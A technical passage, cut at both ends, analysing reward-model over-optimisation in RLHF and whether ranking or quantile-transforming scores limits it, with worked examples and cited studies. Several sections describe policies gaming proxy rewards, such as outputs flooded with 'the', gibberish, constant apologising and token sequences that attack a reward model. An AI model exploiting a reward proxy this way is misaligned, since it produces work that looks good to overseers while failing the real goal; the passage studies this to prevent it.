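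In practice, developers estimate the quantile from a limited sample. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference responses per prompt. At that sample size, their error bound gives at least a 95% probability that all estimates for a given prompt are within about 0.14 of the true quantile. Every response that beats all 100 gets a value of 1, so the estimate cannot distinguish among them. Matrenok and colleagues found that generating more reference responses improved performance.

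### What Adam and normalised advantages already remove

Ordinary RLHF is less sensitive to the reward scale than its formulas suggest, partly because of Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps:

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

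v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies g, m and √v by 10, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This holds only if the whole gradient grows by the same factor. If the loss contains a separate KL term, only the reward part grows, and the direction of the step changes.

Adam cancels a scale factor shared by all scores in the run, but not differences in scale between prompts. A prompt whose scores spread over 10 points still gets about ten times the weight of one whose scores spread over 1 point. GRPO removes that difference by normalising each prompt's scores separately.

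Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with groups of two responses. Rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. They consider this a defect because, in their example, a reward of 2 means a response met two goals and a reward of 1 means it met only one. With two responses, z-scores contain no more information than ranks, so ranking can add protection only in groups of three or more.

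The next table compares the methods when there is no KL penalty and every candidate answers the same prompts. The z-score and rank columns refer to policy gradients that normalise or rank within each prompt.

| Distortion of the scores | Raw scores with Adam | Z-scores | Ranks | CMA-ES on mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same factor on all prompts | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
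| Different factor on each prompt | Changes update | No effect | No effect | Can change update |
| Same non-linear curve on all prompts | Changes update | Changes update | No effect | Can change update |
| Best response to a prompt inflated further | Can dominate update | Bounded effect | No effect | Can change update |
| Two responses in the wrong order | Changes update | Changes update | Changes update | Can change update |

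Compared with GRPO, ranking within prompts adds protection only against non-linear distortion and outliers. CMA-ES on mean scores lacks GRPO's protection against scores being multiplied by a different factor on each prompt. However, its fixed weights limit how far one inflated candidate can shift the mean of the search distribution.

No method in the table corrects the order when the reward model ranks two outputs wrongly. *GRRM* (2026), which studies reward models for machine translation, warns that any such error misdirects GRPO's updates. Ranking can make the error more harmful when the two scores are close, because it treats a small gap the same as a large one.

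## Errors of scale and errors of order in a reward model

A reward model can order the responses to a prompt correctly but space their scores wrongly. This is monotone distortion, in which the proxy reward is an increasing function of the gold reward. A reward model can also misorder responses by scoring a worse one above a better one. Ranking removes monotone distortion but not misordering. The premise that over-optimisation comes partly from the size of the scores therefore depends on how much harm monotone distortion does by itself.

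### Six responses and two faulty proxies

Suppose a prompt has six possible responses, A to F. The distorted proxy below matches the gold reward except that it scores F at 100 instead of 5. The misordered proxy matches it except that it scores B at 6 instead of 1.

| Response | Share of reference responses | Gold reward | Distorted proxy | Misordered proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
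| B | 2% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 8% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 13% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 70% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 2% | 5 | 100 | 5 |

The next table shows which response each optimiser chooses if it reaches its global optimum, with the average gold reward in brackets. The reference policy's average is 3.47.

| Optimiser | Distorted proxy | Misordered proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on raw scores | F (5) | B (1) |
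| Policy gradient on ranks | F (5) | B (1) |
| CMA-ES on mean score | F (5) | B (1) |
| Raw scores with a KL penalty, τ = 1 | F (5) | Mostly E (3.52) |
| Reference quantiles with a KL penalty, τ = 0.3 | Mostly E (3.96) | Mostly E (3.74) |

Without a penalty, an error of 95 points in F's score does not lower the gold reward, while an error of 5 points in B's score lowers it by 4 points. In both cases, selecting by rank gives the same response as selecting by raw score.

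With a penalty, the two methods choose different responses. Ranking earns less gold reward than gradient ascent on the distorted proxy, where F really is the best response, and slightly more on the misordered one. The size of these differences depends on the coefficients, and with a small enough coefficient both methods choose B.

The misordered proxy also produces the typical course of over-optimisation. As τ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the average gold reward under the raw-score optimum falls from 3.67 to 3.52 to 2.39, and without a penalty it reaches 1. The distorted proxy cannot produce such a fall. The derivative of the average gold reward with respect to 1/τ is the covariance of gold and proxy reward under the policy, which is never negative when one reward is an increasing function of the other.

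### Why ranks and raw scores share a destination

The table illustrates a general objection to the case for ranking. A function f and any strictly increasing transformation g(f) have the same maximiser, because if f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x, then g(f(x*)) ≥ g(f(x)) as well. So if a rank-based method and a gradient method both reach the proxy's global optimum, they get the same gold reward, even if that reward is low.

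The objection assumes that the policy can choose the best response to each prompt independently. When a better answer to one prompt means a worse answer to another, the scale of the scores affects the trade-off. Ranking can also change the path and speed of training, the local optimum where a run gets stuck, and how far the policy has moved when training stops.

If the steps are very small, the reward model's scale affects only the speed of input-gradient ascent. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(f(x)) is g′(f(x)) times the gradient of f(x), so the two gradients point the same way and differ only in length. With larger steps, this difference can lead the optimiser to a different local optimum.

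A policy gradient averages over many responses, so distortion can also change its direction. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple policy in which each response has its own adjustable logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. Small policy-gradient steps change each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage.

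On the distorted proxy, this rule first makes the policy slightly worse. F's score of 100 raises the average proxy reward to 5.37, so E, which scores 4, has a negative advantage and loses probability. Because E's gold reward is above average, this lowers the average gold reward from 3.47 to about 3.4 before F gains most of the probability and raises it to 5. Using ranks avoids this initial dip because E ranks above average and gains probability. However, E's logit initially grows about nine times as fast as F's, so the policy stays near E for longer.

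Shang and colleagues proved that a policy gradient can stay near a fairly good response for an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough. In one of their simulations, the best response had a gold reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. Training on the gold rewards stalled at 0.8. When the proxy scored the 0.8 response as −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Misordering responses can therefore speed up improvement, and an error can slow it down even if it preserves the order.

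*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model's scores for the policy's responses have little variance, even if the scores order the responses perfectly. Ranking responses within the current group avoids this because the ranks always have the same spread.

These effects on the optimisation path are consistent with the results of Fu and colleagues, who obtained a large gain by passing reward scores through an S-shaped curve that kept the order of the responses to each prompt. Their result supports the premise for training runs of ordinary length, but it does not show that the size of the scores determines where optimisation eventually leads.

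### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways optimising a measure can fail. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.

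Regressional Goodhart has an exact formula when everything is normally distributed. Let the gold reward X and the error Z be independent, with means of zero and variances σ_X² and σ_Z². The proxy is P = X + Z. Define

b = σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Z²)

The covariance of X and P is σ_X², because Z is independent of X. It follows that

Cov(X − bP, P) = σ_X² − b·(σ_X² + σ_Z²) = 0

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − bP averages zero whatever value P takes. Therefore

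E[X | P = p] = b·p

Gao and colleagues also proved a version for non-zero means and showed that the formula holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow limits.

Since b is always positive, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Suppose the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, so that b is 1/4. The best of 10 samples then has an average proxy reward of 3.1 and an average gold reward of 0.8, while the best of 1,000 has averages of 6.5 and 1.6. The gap between the two averages widens, but the average gold reward still rises.

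There is plenty of misordering in this example. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived the share of pairs that such a proxy orders correctly. Their integral simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√b)/π

With b = 1/4, the accuracy is 67%, so a proxy can misrank a third of pairs without over-optimisation, as long as its errors are normally distributed and independent of quality.

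A fall in gold reward requires a different pattern of error. One possibility is heavy-tailed error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy scores. Another possibility is that the reward model misorders responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

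For example, suppose one response in a thousand is gibberish with a gold reward of −3 and a proxy reward of 6. For all other responses, gold reward and error are independent and normal with variance 1. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

| Responses drawn | Chance that at least one is gibberish | Average gold reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
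| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.0 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | −2.4 |

Only 0.2% of random pairs include gibberish, so the proxy's accuracy stays close to the 75% it would have without gibberish, and an accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. Ranking would not help either, because choosing the top response already depends only on how the proxy orders the responses.

A policy gradient reaches rare responses gradually, which offers some protection. Shang and colleagues proved that if the proxy is wrong only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on the proxy or the gold reward gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. For one unit of training time in their model, with errors of up to 1 point and features of length 1, the bound guarantees that the two policies stay within 1% of each other if those responses have a combined probability below about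 9 in 10 million. For two units, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. The limit is inversely proportional to the size of the largest error, so large errors are more dangerous even with a policy gradient.

### Is the order more reliable than the spacing?

Reward models learn from people's comparisons, so they might learn the order of responses better than the distances between them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make the best case for relying on order in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only needs to match the true reward up to an increasing transformation, a property they call order consistency. They add that predicting the exact probability that people will prefer one response to another may be harder.

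Their analysis of the Bradley-Terry model supports part of this. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the estimated reward differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. However, their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a probability close to the true and estimated chances that one response wins. This factor is 4 for an even match and about 101 when one response wins 99% of the time. The bound is therefore much looser for large reward differences, and ranking discards the size of those differences.

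But this reply also weakens the case for ranking. Sun and colleagues consider it enough for a reward model to order outputs correctly, because an increasing transformation of the reward does not change the result of optimisation. If that is true, errors in the spacing between rewards do not change the result either, and ranking can improve only the path optimisation takes to reach it.

Sparse data can also lead a reward model to put options in the wrong order. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two options 1,000 times, and the first and third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to completion places the third option infinitely far above the first. Ranking the options removes the infinite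 margin but still puts the third option first.

Stopping the reward model's training early can correct this error. Zhu and colleagues showed that after one gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). The first option would typically have about 460 net wins and the third only 1, so the first would score higher. Their method, which gradually replaces the recorded choices with the model's predicted probabilities, also reduces the influence of rare comparisons. In their language-model experiments, the gold reward kept growing under this method, while under ordinary training it began to fall within a few thousand steps.

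More comparisons do not help if annotators consistently favour the wrong feature. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who notice only part of the difference in quality and otherwise follow a default, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A Bradley-Terry model can fit these choices perfectly, but it reverses a pair whenever the default outweighs the difference the annotators noticed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, so the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

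Gao and colleagues give an example from one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer "A sponge" scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model, while a description of a tornado scored 0.90 and −0.34. The response with the highest proxy score was the sponge among 10 samples, the tornado among 100, and a pothole among 30,000, and the pothole scored higher than the sponge on the gold model. Misordering on one prompt can thus make the gold reward fall and then rise again as more responses are sampled, and the gold model can be wrong too.

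### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

If misordering causes most of the harm, reward models that order more pairs correctly should produce better policies. Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they measured how much a policy optimised against the proxy improved the gold reward, as a share of the improvement from optimising against the gold model. The shortfall is the policy's regret.

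Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues then compared several ways of scoring a reward model, using five responses per prompt. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the policy's result.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of its scores with gold scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
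| Correlation of its ranks with gold ranks | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Error in its predicted preference probabilities | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Agreement on scores predicted the result no better than agreement on ranks, and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities hardly mattered. This suggests that discarding the spacing between scores loses little useful information, but also that errors in the spacing caused little of the harm. The experiment did not test either claim directly, because it varied the label noise and not the shape of the score scale.

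Where the errors occur also matters. The most informative test pairs for PPO paired a highly ranked response with a middling one, while for best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which makes the order near the top more important. They also found that proxies of similar accuracy could behave very differently under best-of-n. With one gold model, the gold reward barely fell as n increased, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

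Shang and colleagues found a weaker relation with a more varied set of reward models. They used a policy gradient to train four small language models against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The correlation usually improved when they ignored misorderings in which the worse response still scored below the policy's average, since a policy gradient tends to make such responses less likely anyway. Their result may differ from Wen and colleagues' main result because reward models from different sources vary in more ways than label noise. Accuracy also predicted results less well when Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data.

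*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, shows a similar contrast between optimisers. Its scores strongly predict results under best-of-n sampling, but RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model were trained from the same base model.

### Order away from the training data

Accuracy tests use existing responses, while optimisation searches for new ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still have large positive errors in the region where the policy ends up. No general result guarantees that the order of the model's scores stays more reliable than their spacing under this shift. In the gibberish example, the order is wrong in the region that optimisation favours.

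A reward model can also misrank outputs before the policy has moved far. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, so rescaling the scores would probably have helped little.

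New comparisons can correct how the reward model orders the responses the policy currently produces. Wolf and colleagues repeatedly collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model on all the data so far, and restarted the policy from the reference policy. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences. But in every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again once the policy had drifted far enough. Comparing whole distributions of scores does not distinguish misordering from non-linear distortion.

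## Rare responses with extreme scores

A KL penalty can fail to restrain a policy if a few very rare responses have enormous scores. This failure comes from the size of the scores, which ranking ignores, so it is the strongest theoretical argument for ranking.

### How extreme scores defeat a KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) modelled the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and studied when a KL penalty still leads to good outcomes. The answer depends on how fast the probability of a score above x falls as x grows. The upper tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as under a power law. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

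Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail and a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any target reward and any KL limit, some policy has a mean proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit. The theorem assumes nothing about how the error relates to the gold reward. It applies to language models as long as the score depends only on the finished text.

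The proof builds such a policy by making all responses above a high threshold more likely by the same factor. For example, let the probability of a score above M be 1/M², and take M = 1,000,000. The reference policy then gives such a response once in a trillion times. Raising this to once in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the mean proxy reward, even if these responses score only just over a million. (If their scores follow the same formula, they average two million and the gain is 2,000.) The cost is small:

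KL = 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

With a higher threshold, the same gain costs even less:

| Threshold M | Probability under the reference policy | Raised to | Minimum gain in mean proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | About 1,000 | 1.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | About 1,000 | 0.02 nats |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00001 | About 1,000 | 0.0002 nats |

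Kwa and colleagues proved that when the scores have light tails, the possible gain in mean reward shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, for instance, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.2 points.

In the example, 999 responses in 1,000 still follow the reference policy, so the gold reward hardly changes while the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A developer who caps the divergence tightly may get this outcome, which wastes the training but does little damage. A fixed penalty per nat of divergence is riskier, because a policy that gives only responses scoring above a million has a divergence of 27.6 nats. The penalty would have to exceed about 36,000 points per nat to outweigh that policy's proxy reward.

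The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues produced one by training a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO. The gold reward was a reward model's score, and the proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty with a target divergence of 0.5. The text was still reasonable midway through training, but the model later filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

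Another theorem gives conditions under which a KL penalty is enough. Suppose the gold reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, the gold reward has no upper limit, and the proxy's distribution is continuous. Then the expected gold reward grows without limit as the penalty is weakened towards zero.

### Capping the density ratio with reference quantiles

Replacing each score by its reference quantile q, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score lower, removes the extreme values. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight τ then has the density ratio

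density ratio = exp(q/τ) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(q/τ) over the reference policy's responses, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. For raw scores, Z depends on the whole distribution of scores and can be infinite. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if no responses tie, so Matrenok and colleagues could calculate Z exactly:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/τ) dq = τ × (exp(1/τ) − 1)

The density ratio is largest for the top response, where q = 1:

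largest density ratio = exp(1/τ) / Z = 1 / (τ × (1 − exp(−1/τ)))

For τ = 0.1, this is almost exactly 10. A class of responses can therefore become at most ten times as common as it was under the reference policy, however high the reward model scores it. The responses that score above a million would go from one in a trillion to at most one in 100 billion.

Clipping or squashing the scores to the range 0 to 1 also prevents an infinite proxy reward, but it puts a much looser cap on how much more common a rare class of responses can become. If nearly all responses score close to 0 and a rare class scores 1, then Z is close to 1, and with τ = 0.1 the class can become about 22,000 (exp(10)) times as common. Quantiles avoid this because half of the reference responses always lie above 0.5, a tenth above 0.9, and so on.

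The cap applies to good responses too. If the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in a million responses, the optimal policy with τ = 0.1 gives it at most once in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues raise a similar objection to bounding rewards when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

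The gibberish example from the previous section shows the effect the cap can have when the proxy overrates one bad response in a thousand. The table gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

| Reward and penalty weight | KL divergence | Share of gibberish | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, τ = 1 | 1.4 nats | 13% | 0.5 |
| Reference quantile, τ = 0.1 | 1.3 nats | 1% | 1.0 |
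| Raw score, τ = 0.5 | 5.6 nats | 75% | −1.7 |
| Reference quantile, τ = 0.001 | 5.9 nats | 62% | −1.0 |

At about 1.3 nats, the quantile policy earns twice the gold reward of the other policy, although the proxy misorders gibberish just as badly for both. At nearly 6 nats, both policies produce mostly gibberish. A penalty weight τ of 0.001 lets a response's probability grow up to a thousandfold, which is enough for a class of responses that began at one in a thousand to make up most of the output. The cap therefore protects only against responses whose initial probability is much lower than τ.

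Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap: if each draw has probability p of landing in a given class of responses, the chosen response belongs to that class with probability at most n × p. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the optimal policy on quantiles approximates best-of-n with n = 1/τ + 1, or 11 samples for τ = 0.1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same cap to bound how badly the proxy misorders responses. If the proxy's win rates against other responses are wrong by 1% on average under the reference policy, they are wrong by at most 10% on average for the responses that best-of-10 selects.

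### An experiment that changes only the size of the scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2026) raised each proxy reward score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which gave the reward a heavy tail without changing the order of the scores. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

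This is good evidence that the size of the scores alone can cause over-optimisation. An optimiser that ranked the responses to each prompt would have treated the original scores and all three transformed versions alike. But Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on ranks, so they did not measure how much ranking would have reduced the loss of gold reward. They saw a similar collapse when they added heavy-tailed noise to the scores. Noise also changes the order of the responses, so ranking could prevent only part of that harm.

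Their own remedy leaves the scores alone and changes the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α penalises large density ratios more severely than KL does:

Rényi divergence = ln(average of (density ratio)^α over reference responses) / (α − 1)

In the million-point example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats. In the experiments, with Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. So a developer can limit the influence of rare responses without ranking them. The theoretical guarantee covers tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not the power law in the example.

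### How the cap compounds over rounds

Ranking within the current group limits each step but not the whole run. Suppose an optimiser keeps the top half of the policy's responses in each round and then trains the policy to reproduce their distribution. No response can more than double in probability in one round. In general, keeping the top share s caps the density ratio at 1/s. But the next round starts from the new policy, so the caps multiply:

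density ratio after k rounds ≤ (1/s)^k

With s = 1/2, a response's share of the output can grow by a factor of up to 1,024 in ten rounds, so gibberish that began as one response in a thousand can come to make up nearly all of it. Over 40 rounds the limit is about 1.1 trillion, enough for responses that began at one in a trillion to do the same. These responses take over because they rank first in every round, and they would take over just as fast with a score of 7 as with a score of a million.

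The cap for reference quantiles also compounds if developers replace the reference policy between rounds. Matrenok and colleagues note that the Llama 3 models had several rounds of preference training, each with an updated reference policy. With such updates, quantile rewards with τ = 0.1 would allow a factor of 10 after the first round, 100 after the second and 1,000 after the third. Keeping the original reference policy throughout avoids this compounding.

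CMA-ES has neither cap when it ranks candidates by mean score, because one extreme score can still determine a candidate's rank. To get the caps, a developer has to rank or quantile-transform the scores of individual responses before averaging them.

### When ranking cannot recover the benefit

Even if no extreme score dominates an update, very strong selection can lose all the benefit of optimisation. Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler optimiser that keeps every response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Which responses it keeps depends only on the order of the scores, so any result about it also holds for ranking.

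They assumed that the gold reward and the error are independent, that the gold reward has a finite mean, and that the error has a subexponential tail (a regular kind of heavy tail) sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's. Then, as the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to the average before selection. This happens because a very high score is nearly always due to a huge error, which is equally likely whatever the gold reward.

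For example, suppose half of the responses have a gold reward of +1 and half have −1, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. If the threshold t is at least 2, the average gold reward of the selected responses is 2t/(t² + 1), which falls as t rises.

| Proxy threshold | Share of responses kept | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.20 |
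| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Keeping roughly the top half works well, but keeping only the top ten-thousandth is almost as bad as choosing at random. If the errors were normally distributed, the average would instead approach 1 as the threshold rose.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 samples. In most of these simulations, quality varied twice as much as the error, so the proxy was quite accurate for ordinary responses. When the error was normally distributed, the gold reward kept rising with n. In five of six simulations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, the gold reward began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 samples. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never helped noticeably.

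The harm comes from choosing the very highest-scoring responses, so making selection less extreme helps more than changing the score scale. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied a softer version of best-of-n, which draws one of the n responses at random and favours those with higher scores. It reduced over-optimisation, especially when the proxy was poor. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusted the strength of selection for each prompt according to the distribution of scores near the top. This worked better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods use the size of the scores, which ranking discards, to decide how strongly to favour the top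 responses.

### The tails of real reward models

The case for ranking is strongest if real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. These errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited response length can give only finitely many responses, so the scores have a maximum. In practice, the case depends on whether scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that an optimiser can reach.

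Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, and took this as a strong sign, though not proof, that the errors were also light-tailed.

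Samples of this size are too small to reveal responses that occur once in a trillion samples, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. That is a large divergence for a small gain, the opposite of the million-point example, although a stronger search might find a more exploitable sequence.

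Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave to attempts at competition mathematics. In all nine additional cases it plots, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well, although the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks. Aouad and colleagues also found clear departures from a normal distribution when they plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts.

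However, estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the tails of toxicity scores using an index that is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. The scores were probabilities, and four models had indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. That conversion preserves the order of the scores, so a heavy tail can be a feature of the scale alone.

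Over-optimisation can also occur when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues noted that their theorems predict no over-optimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in practice. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely among mediocre responses and not at all among very good or very bad ones. Selecting for the highest proxy reward then yields mediocre responses, so the gold reward again returns to its starting mean.

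Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct responses had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. If both groups have normally distributed scores, a wrong answer eventually wins as n grows, at a point of roughly

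n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For example, if correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, n* is about 260. Ranking cannot prevent this reversal, because best-of-n already uses only the order of the scores.

The reliability of the top scores also depends on which policy wrote the responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studied 13 learned reward models under best-of-n selection. When one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, chose among 32 responses per task on a set of programming tasks, accuracy was about 1 percentage point below its peak for responses from Llama 3 8B, but 18 points below for responses from Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who has checked a reward model on one policy's responses therefore cannot assume that its top scores are reliable for another's.

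Optimisation can also make the tails heavier as the policy changes during training. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by searching for token sequences with abnormally high scores, which may be nonsense as text. They gave the reward model the response without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's. Scores from the attacked model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Measurements on ordinary text had shown little sign of such a tail. Ranking would have removed only the advantage these sequences got from the size of their scores.

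## Selection pressure that does not fade as rewards level off

The third premise of the case for ranking is that discarding the size of the scores prevents more harm than the loss of information causes. The main objection is that ranking discards useful information late in training. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt often become nearly equal in quality, and the remaining differences in score come mostly from reward-model error. The small size of these differences is a sign that they no longer matter, but ranking treats them the same as large ones.

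### Ten points or a thousandth of a point

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt early in training and four more late in training. The gaps between the late scores are in the same proportions as the early gaps, but 10,000 times smaller.

| Response | Early score | Late score | Early score minus mean | Late score minus mean | Z-score, both times | Rank weight, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
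| Worst | 1 | 20.0001 | −4.5 | −0.00045 | −1.24 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 20.0004 | −1.5 | −0.00015 | −0.41 | −0.67 |
| Second | 6 | 20.0006 | +0.5 | +0.00005 | +0.14 | +0.67 |
| Best | 11 | 20.0011 | +5.5 | +0.00055 | +1.51 | +2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the best early response to the worst 99.995% of the time, but the best late response to the worst only 50.025% of the time. A rank-based update is equally strong in both cases, because a strictly increasing function turns the early scores into the late ones, and such functions don't change ranks.

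*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often a noisy judge gives a response in a GRPO group an advantage with the wrong sign. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, and a response's gold reward is d above the mean of its group of G. Then

chance of a positive advantage = Φ(d / (s × √(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table applies this to a group of eight with s = 0.5, for a response one standard deviation above the group's mean gold reward.

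| Standard deviation of gold rewards | Standard deviation of scores | Share of score variance due to error | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.06 | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 20% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 96% | 58% |

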